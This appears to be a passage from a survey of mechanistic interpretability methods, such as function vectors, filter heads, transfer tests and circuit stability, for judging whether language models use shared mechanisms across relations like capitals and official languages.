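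The two methods selected mostly different heads. In all four models, the top five heads from each method had none in common, and the top 20 shared at most four. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, the top 100 shared 28 heads, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

Function vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal between the open-ended and multiple-choice formats. This was true even for three heads in Llama 3.1 70B that ranked in the top ten for every format. These heads contribute to the answer in every format but write a different state in each, so even a single relation can involve the same heads without having the same representation.

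Opiełka and colleagues then tested both kinds of vector on prompts that mixed antonym pairs with translations from English to French. Given "salty", Llama 3.1 70B tended to translate it. They added an antonym vector taken from one of the three formats and recorded which tokens gained the most probability.

| Format that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English examples | "sweet", +56 points | "sweet", +49 points |
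| French examples | The first letters of two French words, +31 and +27 points | "sweet", +54 points |
| Multiple choice | An opening bracket, +53 points | "sweet", +35 points |

The function vectors carried the format along with the relation, while the concept vectors carried mostly the relation. In a test with Spanish prompts, concept vectors from English examples made the model more likely to give the Spanish antonym, as expected if they encode the relation separately from the language. Across all the tests, concept vectors had smaller but more consistent effects than function vectors.

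It is less clear that the model normally relies on concept vectors. They had almost no effect when the prompt contained no examples, so they seem to strengthen a relation that is already present. Opiełka and colleagues also multiplied both kinds of vector by 10 or 15, which may have pushed the activations outside their usual range. When they patched individual heads between formats, the top five always included some function-vector heads and never a concept-vector head. But when the target prompts were multiple-choice, no head raised the probability of the right answer by more than about 0.02, so it is unclear which heads matter most there.

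The heads whose representations are most similar across two relations may contribute little to the answers, so a transfer test should use heads that affect the answers. It should also repeat the transfer in a second format.

### Relations between objects in images

*Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (Fu, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to OpenFlamingo-4B and Qwen3-VL-4B, which process both images and text. In one set of artificial images, several objects surrounded a central one. Each prompt gave four examples of a relation, such as "above", then named the central object in a new image. The model had to name the object in that relation to it. For each relation, Fu and colleagues summed the average outputs of the ten heads with the largest effects.

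They also trained each vector on 1,000 more images while keeping the model fixed. The table shows accuracy on new images of objects that did not appear in training.

| Method | OpenFlamingo-4B | Qwen3-VL-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | 9.4% | 21.3% |
| Original function vector | 11% | 23.3% |
| Trained function vector | 13.6% | 72.2% |

In Qwen3-VL, the trained vector shows that the later layers can use one fixed instruction for many different objects. It is much weaker evidence of what the heads normally carry, since training can add information the heads never supplied. Before training, the vector was only slightly better than the examples.

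Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for above, below, left and right to handle diagonal relations. They weighted each vector by how strongly it supported the right answer in one example image:

weight of relation t = P(answer | v(t)) / Σ P(answer | v(t′)), summed over the four relations t′

If the vectors for "above" and "right" each give the answer a probability of 0.4 and the other two each give it 0.1, the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. On new images, Qwen3-VL scored 45.1% with the combined vectors and 28.7% with four examples in the prompt.

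This would be evidence of a shared operation if the later layers treated the combination as a point between "above" and "right". A simpler explanation is that one of the vectors produces the result by itself. In an image with one object in each diagonal position, the vector for "above" alone would narrow the choice to two objects, and guessing between them would be right half the time. Fu and colleagues compared the combined vectors with prompts containing zero, one or four examples. Comparing them with the best single vector would help separate the two explanations.

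### Four kinds of evidence about one head

Function vectors usually supply a request that the prompt leaves unclear. The test with capitals and languages is harder because the target prompt already contains a request for a language, which the patch has to override. Quirke, whose clock-time result appeared at the start, tested whether individual heads could override such a request. The study separates four kinds of evidence.

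1. **Necessity:** removing the head damages the task.
2. **Decodability:** a linear probe can read information about the task from the head's output.
3. **Repair:** after the head's removal, restoring its normal output in the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. **Transfer:** moving the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the original one.

Quirke tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral) on arithmetic, comparisons, properties of numbers, dates and clock times. Each transfer used two prompts with opposite requests, such as adding and subtracting time. Quirke used three main controls to check for other explanations for a change in the answer.

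| Control | Where the inserted state comes from | What an equally large effect would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Another prompt that asks for the target's own computation | The state carries general context |
| Same answer | A prompt with a different computation but the target's answer | The state carries the answer or general context |
| Random | A random change of the same size | Any disturbance would have this effect |

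The table shows six heads that looked promising by the first three kinds of evidence. The third column gives the largest share of the damage repaired by restoring the head at prompt positions. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the answer that the source prompt's computation would produce.

| Model and task | Head | Repair | Change after transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
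| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

Only two heads raised the source answer noticeably, and in both cases a control had at least as large an effect. In Qwen, the same-computation control raised it by 1.338, and answers in impossible formats also became more likely. In Mistral, the transfer narrowed the source answer's gap behind the correct answer by 0.236, and the matching control narrowed it by 0.279. No head or group of heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests.

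Quirke also reports that the top five heads for one type of task never recurred in the top five for another, in any of the three models. This looks like evidence against shared mechanisms, but the selection method makes it likely in advance:

selectivity = damage to the head's own task − largest damage to any other task

A head that matters equally for arithmetic and clock times has a selectivity of zero or less, so it is unlikely to appear on either list. This affects the transfer tests less, because a head could still be used for both adding and subtracting clock times.

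### Could the test have detected a transfer?

A negative result means little if the method can't detect a successful transfer, so Quirke looked for cases where the method should work. Adding a function vector to prompts that didn't specify which comparison to make raised Qwen's success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But when the prompt specified the opposite comparison, the same vector left the rate at zero. These results show that the method can supply a comparison missing from the prompt, but not that it can override one already there.

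To test overriding, Quirke trained a two-layer transformer on addition and subtraction, keeping only the last digit of each answer. Only one of three training runs produced a compact state for the operation. In that run, the intervention raised the override success rate from 0.04 to 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. This shows that overriding can work for a residual-stream direction in a toy model, but not that it would detect an operation carried by attention heads in a large one.

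Quirke also tried to switch Qwen between addition and subtraction inside longer calculations, such as (a + b) × c, by adding a direction from the residual stream. The model gave the other operation's answer in none of 32 attempts at either switch. If the true success rate were 10.9%, the chance of no successes in 32 attempts would be only 2.5%, so a large effect is unlikely. However, adding the direction barely changed the output for one of the two switches.

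The main study also ran the full transfer test on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task and fixed templates. It tested neither MLP blocks nor large groups of heads. Quirke therefore concludes only that the first three kinds of evidence don't imply the fourth, which leaves open whether these models have an operation that can transfer.

### Filter heads

Moving a state between prompts worked in a task where the model picks an item from a list. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-70B a list of objects followed by a question, such as which one is a fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain heads attend to the fruit. Sharma and colleagues took these heads' queries from a prompt asking for a fruit and put them into a prompt that had a different list and asked for a vehicle. The heads then attended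 to the fruit in the new list.

Changing one head was often too weak to change the answer, because other heads counteracted it. Sharma and colleagues therefore searched for a group of heads by learning a value m for every head, either 0 or 1:

new query = m · (query from the source prompt) + (1 − m) · (query from the target prompt)

The training favoured values of m that made the model choose the predicted item while changing few heads. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. The training used only questions about object categories, but Sharma and colleagues then tested the same heads on other questions. A transfer counts as successful if the predicted item becomes the most probable one in the list.

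| What the question asks for | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| A category of object | 86.3% |
| A person's profession | 83.6% |
| The country of a landmark | 57.6% |
| A person's nationality | 50.4% |
| A word that rhymes | 4.1% |

Professions, nationalities and the countries of landmarks are factual relations, so this experiment is close to the test with capitals and languages. A successful transfer produced an answer that differed from those of both the source and target prompts, like "Rome" in the earlier example. The success rate was still 80% when the source list contained no valid answer, so the queries must carry the request rather than a chosen item. Rhyming probably depends on other components.

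This study also goes further than the work on function vectors by showing which components use the setting. Sharma and colleagues transferred the queries as before and also swapped the keys of the predicted item and an unrelated one. The model then predicted the unrelated item in 78.3% of cases. The heads therefore compare a request in the query with information about each item in the keys. The same heads do this for objects and professions, which is good evidence of a shared operation with a relation-specific setting.

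The model also relies on these heads in its ordinary behaviour. When Sharma and colleagues let the heads read only the marker at the start of the text, accuracy at picking an item fell from 100% to 22.5%. Doing the same to random heads left it at 99.6%. This check is needed because the search selected heads for their success in transfer, and such a search, like DAS, can find pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

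The shared operation covers only part of the task. To find an actor in a list, the model must already have added information about each person's profession to the vector at their name, and it may do this differently for professions and nationalities. When Sharma and colleagues added text that prompted the model to recall the relevant facts, transfers for nationalities and landmarks improved by about ten points. This suggests that some failures came from incomplete information about the items, not from a failure to transfer the request.

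Filter heads override an explicit request in a large language model, which none of Quirke's positive controls did. But the two studies don't contradict each other. Quirke moved the outputs of at most five heads, chosen for the damage their removal caused, in models about a tenth of the size. Sharma and colleagues moved the queries of 79 heads, chosen because they transferred well. If other heads compensate for a small patch, Quirke's method could miss an operation spread across many heads. Alternatively, clock arithmetic may have no such operation, or MLP blocks may carry it out. Transferring a larger group of heads in Quirke's tasks, with the same matched controls, would help distinguish these explanations.

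The transfer also depends on the order of the prompt. When the question came before the list, success fell almost to zero. Sharma and colleagues suspected that the model was checking each item as it read the list and marking those that matched. To test this, they replaced the vectors at the items so that only one item's vector came from a prompt in which that item matched the question. This item answered neither the source question nor the target question. When they patched the final positions in early to middle layers, the model consistently chose it. When the question came after the list, the marked item had little influence.

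The same model can therefore answer the same question through two different mechanisms. If a state fails to transfer between two relations, the researcher should check that a transfer known to work succeeds with the same prompt order before concluding that the relations use separate mechanisms.

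## How the kinds of evidence compare in strength

The methods differ in which of the four rival explanations they can rule out: components that every task uses, answers of the same type, prompts with the same template, and different components that write the same representation.

In the table, "yes" means the method excludes the rival by design. "Add" is followed by the control a researcher would need.

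| Method | Components every task uses | Same type of answer | Same template | Same representation, different components | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | Add prompts with that answer type | Add new templates | No | Christ and colleagues |
| Site patching | Add unrelated tasks | Add prompts with that answer type | Add new templates | No | Boguraev and colleagues |
| Head attribution | Add unrelated tasks | Add prompts with that answer type | Add new templates | Yes | Kumon and Yanaka |
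| Routing tests | Add unrelated tasks | Add prompts with that answer type | Add new templates | Yes | Merullo and colleagues |
| Cross-task faithfulness with specificity | Yes | Add prompts with that answer type | Add new templates | Yes | Hanna and colleagues for faithfulness, Li and Subramani for specificity |
| Sparse features | Often | Add prompts with that answer type | Add new templates | Only if traced through heads | Deng and colleagues |
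| Controlled transfer | Yes | Yes | Add new templates | Only if the state comes from known heads | Quirke, Sharma and colleagues |

The methods differ mainly in the first and fourth columns. The two middle columns hardly vary, because ruling out those rival explanations depends mostly on the choice of prompts. A researcher worried about templates or answer types will usually gain more from better control prompts than from a more elaborate method.

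One method is stronger than another if, without extra controls, it rules out every rival explanation the other does and at least one more. By this standard, site patching is stronger than probing, and head attribution is stronger than site patching. Some methods can't be ranked this way, because each is better at ruling out a different rival. For example, routing tests identify which components carry information, which features alone don't show. But features are better at separating what a particular task needs from what every task needs, because a general-purpose head can write different features for different tasks.

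Routing tests and feature comparisons can also each miss differences between relations that the other detects. A routing test can find a shared route even if the head copies different information for each relation, and comparing features can reveal that difference. But if the same France feature reaches "is" through different heads, the two relations will look identical in a feature comparison, and only a routing test will separate them.

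This ranking applies only to positive results. A successful controlled transfer is some of the best evidence that relations share a mechanism, but a failed one is weak evidence that they don't.

### A worked study design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model uses one mechanism to find a country's capital and its official language, and whether it uses the same mechanism to find opposites. Addition is the unrelated control task. The prompts are "The capital of France is", "The official language of France is", "The opposite of hot is" and "The sum of 3 and 4 is", along with versions that use many other countries, words and numbers. The researcher keeps only countries with one official language and questions that the model answers correctly.

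This choice of prompts rules out two of the rival explanations in advance. All four tasks have the same template, so the template can't explain why two of them look more alike than the others. Each task also has a different type of answer, so a shared answer type can't explain it either.

The researcher uses half of the capital prompts to find the relevant components and keeps the other half for comparison. The second half shows how similar results are when the relation is the same, and addition shows how similar they are when the tasks share only general components. Before running any test, the researcher decides that a result will count against sharing if it is closer to the result for addition than to the result for the second half. If those two results are close to each other, the test is inconclusive.

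The first five tests use pairs of prompts that differ in one country, word or number.

1. Patch the residual stream at "is" and measure recovery at the layer that works best for capitals.
2. Patch each head separately and correlate the head profile with the one for capitals, leaving out heads that matter for all four tasks.
3. Use path patching to find the ten connections that matter most for capitals, then count how many also matter for the other task.
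4. Keep only the capital circuit intact and measure its faithfulness on the other task.
5. Remove the capital circuit and measure the accuracy lost. As a control, remove a random set with the same number of heads and MLP blocks from outside the circuit, as Li and Subramani did.

| Test (invented results) | Capital, second half | Language | Opposite | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recovery at "is" | 91% | 88% | 84% | 86% |
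| 2. Correlation with capital head profile | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 3. Capital connections that also matter | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| 4. Faithfulness of capital circuit | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 5. Accuracy lost without capital circuit | 71 points | 58 points | 13 points | 10 points |

The first test can't show whether the relations share a mechanism, because patching works almost as well for addition as for capitals. In the other four tests, the results for languages are much closer to those for capitals than to those for addition, while the results for opposites are close to those for addition. Removing the random set lowers the score on each task by at most 8 points, so the drop on languages isn't just the result of removing that many components.

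If languages had passed the second test but shared only two of the ten connections, the researcher could have claimed that the relations use the same heads, but not that they use the same route.

The last two tests concern what the shared heads carry, so they apply only to the two relations about countries. In the sixth test, the researcher removes the features that these heads write for each country in the capital prompts. This eliminates 80% of the heads' effect on capitals and 54% of their effect on languages. Removing equally strong features from other tasks eliminates 6% of the effect on languages. By the same rule, with the unrelated features as the comparison instead of addition, the result favours a shared representation.

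In the seventh test, the researcher moves the shared heads' outputs at "is" from "The capital of France is" into "The official language of Italy is". If the heads carry only the country, the model should answer "French". It does so in 31% of such transfers, and in 38% it answers with the first country's capital, here "Paris". The model answers "French" 86% of the time when the outputs come from "The official language of France is", and 1% of the time after a random change of the same size. Because 31% is closer to 1% than to 86%, the result counts against the claim of **same computation**.

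This pattern supports a shared route for capitals and official languages, but not for opposites. The heads seem to carry both the country and some information specific to the relation. To find components that carry only the request for a capital, the researcher would repeat the first five tests with prompt pairs that differ in the relation instead of the country.

### How much circuits vary

The conclusion also depends on which prompts and settings the researcher used. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample and measure how much that estimate varies. When they patched individual connections in GPT-2 Small without using gradients, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often close to half the average effect. With EAP, the faster gradient method, the standard deviation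 often exceeded the average.

They then studied whole circuits in three models on the names task, verb agreement and a task about years. They drew 100 new datasets from the original examples with replacement. Circuits from these datasets had an average overlap of 0.56, compared with 0.79 for new datasets from the same source and 0.80 for paraphrased prompts. The last figure leaves out verb agreement.

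If two capital circuits found from resampled prompts overlap by only 0.56, then an overlap of 0.43 between the capital and language circuits is fairly high.

Changing the method's settings could have an even larger effect. For the names task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of the method found a circuit that overlapped with the most typical one by only 0.07. But both circuits were small, with 9 and 6 connections respectively, so 0.07 means they shared one of 14 distinct connections. Each of the seven circuits compared also gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Since none of them described the model well, their disagreement is weaker evidence about circuits that do.

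Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that unstable circuits don't prove the model lacks a definite mechanism. Some of the variation could come from small samples or from errors in the gradient estimates. Their overlap measure could also miss a stable core of important connections. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

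A comparison between relations can be more stable than the circuits themselves. In the worked design, the researcher could resample the prompts 100 times and repeat every measurement. If languages remain closer to capitals than to addition in 97 of the 100 samples, that result is fairly secure even if the components in each circuit change from sample to sample. But resampling won't remove real variation. For example, the model may use partly different components for France than for a country that rarely appears in its training data.

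### Several circuits that fit equally well

Even unlimited data can't identify the right circuit if several fit the behaviour perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this non-identifiability. They studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

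This network contained 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates. A separate search for neurons that matched the steps of two candidate algorithms found 159 matches in which every swap of internal values had the predicted effect. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

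When more than one circuit can compute a relation, the measured overlap between two relations can depend on which circuits the method finds. Suppose a model can produce capitals using only heads A and B or only heads C and D, and languages using only A and B or only E and F. A method that returns one circuit per relation could find A and B for both, giving complete overlap, or C and D for capitals, giving none.

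An explanation can be useful without being unique. An engineer who plans to edit A and B mainly needs to know whether the edit will change the model's answers about languages, and an experiment can settle that. This is a good reason to treat circuits as practical tools, but it is weaker support for the claim that two relations share a mechanism, because that claim depends on what the model actually uses.

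Stricter tests are a better answer to that problem. Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, so a circuit could pass even if the full network relied on something else. In their experiments, preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. They suggest that an explanation should also account for the components it leaves out. In the example, the researcher could remove only A and B from the intact model, then only C and D, then all four together. If only the last removal damages performance on capitals, the two pairs are probably backups for each other. Combining different kinds of evidence should help too, since a circuit that fits the outputs by chance is less likely to also pass routing and transfer tests.

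It is also unclear how serious the problem is in language models. The number of explanations fell as the small networks learned more tasks, up to about four. Language models learn far more tasks, but nobody has shown that the number keeps falling, and the small networks were not transformers. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

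### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers who search for a match between a network and an algorithm face a related problem. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that there isn't a unique way to map one onto the other. The number of possible matches depends on how flexible the map can be. DAS, for example, can only rotate an activation before it swaps some of the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replace the rotation with any invertible function φ, which they call an alignment map:

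h_new = φ⁻¹(φ(h_b), with some coordinates replaced by those of φ(h_s))

Here h_b is the activation the researcher changes and h_s is the source of the new values. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any such function, a network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every input produces a different activation and that each layer can produce every possible output. The map can then work like a lookup table. The two activations identify their inputs, which determine the algorithm's output after the swap, and the map returns an activation that produces that output.

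In experiments, flexible maps trained on the names task reached 100% accuracy in Pythia models with random weights, which had learned nothing. A flexible map could likewise make capitals and opposites appear to share a step that the model doesn't have.

The first reply comes from the same study, where the maps failed on test sentences with names that were absent from training, which suggests that they had memorised the names. The maps did work on new examples with familiar names, so the usual practice of holding out some examples isn't a strict enough test unless those examples also contain new content.

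A second reply is to restrict which maps count. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the problem to an older one in philosophy, that too many systems would implement a computation if all it took was some mapping between physical and computational states. They argue that which mappings to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. On this view, even an accurate map explains little if it works only for familiar names.

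Many researchers allow only linear maps. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model's performance improved, while the most flexible maps were accurate from the start. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, although Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify preferring them.

Linear maps can also give misleading evidence. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a map on Pythia 1B that made the gender of a subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural. English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. The map had linked a direction that separates "man" from "woman" to an unrelated direction that affects the verb.

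A simplified example shows how this can happen. An activation is (g, n), where g is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and the model produces "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" have n = −1, so the model produces "is" for both. The map φ(g, n) = (g, n − g) sends the "man" activation to (−1, 0). Replacing the first coordinate with the value for "woman" gives (1, 0), and reversing the map gives g = 1 and n = 0 + 1 = 1. The model now produces "are", which it did for neither original prompt.

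The second case involved a more plausible hypothesis, that Llama 3.1 8B represents whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers. Rotations hadn't found this variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map seemed to. Removing the two dimensions the map used lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other components may have compensated, but this is fairly strong evidence that the model doesn't need those dimensions to add.

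Another check on a learned map is whether the direction that separates the inputs aligns with the direction that changes the output. In both misleading cases the two were perpendicular, while for ordinary subject-verb agreement they could be aligned. If a learned direction appears to be used for both capitals and languages, a researcher should check this alignment, test the direction on new countries and see whether removing it damages both relations. This problem is less likely in the worked design because it doesn't train a map to produce the desired answers.

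### Held-out relations, other models and other seeds

Testing a relation that was not used in the search makes the result less likely to depend on the original prompts. In the worked design, the researcher would fix the list of heads and connections, then try "The currency of France is" and "The first letter of France is". If the route supplies facts about countries, the currency prompt should depend on it and the first-letter prompt should not.

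The first-letter prompt also tests whether the shared route simply carries the country's identity for any purpose. The original design leaves this possibility open because the prompts about capitals and languages both name a country, while the prompts about opposites don't. If the first-letter prompt depends on the same route, this explanation may be right. Capitals and languages would still share the route, but it would have little to do with looking up facts.

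Repeating the study in other models shows how general the finding is. Attention heads with the same number aren't counterparts across models, so the researcher should compare the pattern of results. If the capital and language relations share a mechanism in five models from different developers, the cause is probably something the models have in common, such as training data or architecture. If this holds in only one model, the claim can still be true of that model. Larger models may need more prompts, since Méloux and colleagues found that circuits were less stable in Llama-3.2-1B than in GPT-2 Small.

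Comparing training runs that differ only in their random starting point, or seed, shows whether sharing depends on chance. Of three training runs of Quirke's small arithmetic model, only one formed a strong, compact state for the operation, and it was no more accurate than the other two. Two equally accurate models can therefore differ in whether they have a state that a transfer test could move.

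Few researchers can afford to train a large language model several times. They can more easily compare checkpoints from one run, but these share a starting point, so they can't replace separate seeds. The choice of checkpoint also matters. In OLMo-2-1B, Li and Subramani found that the components in a task's circuit recurred more consistently within the first 32 billion tokens of training than later.
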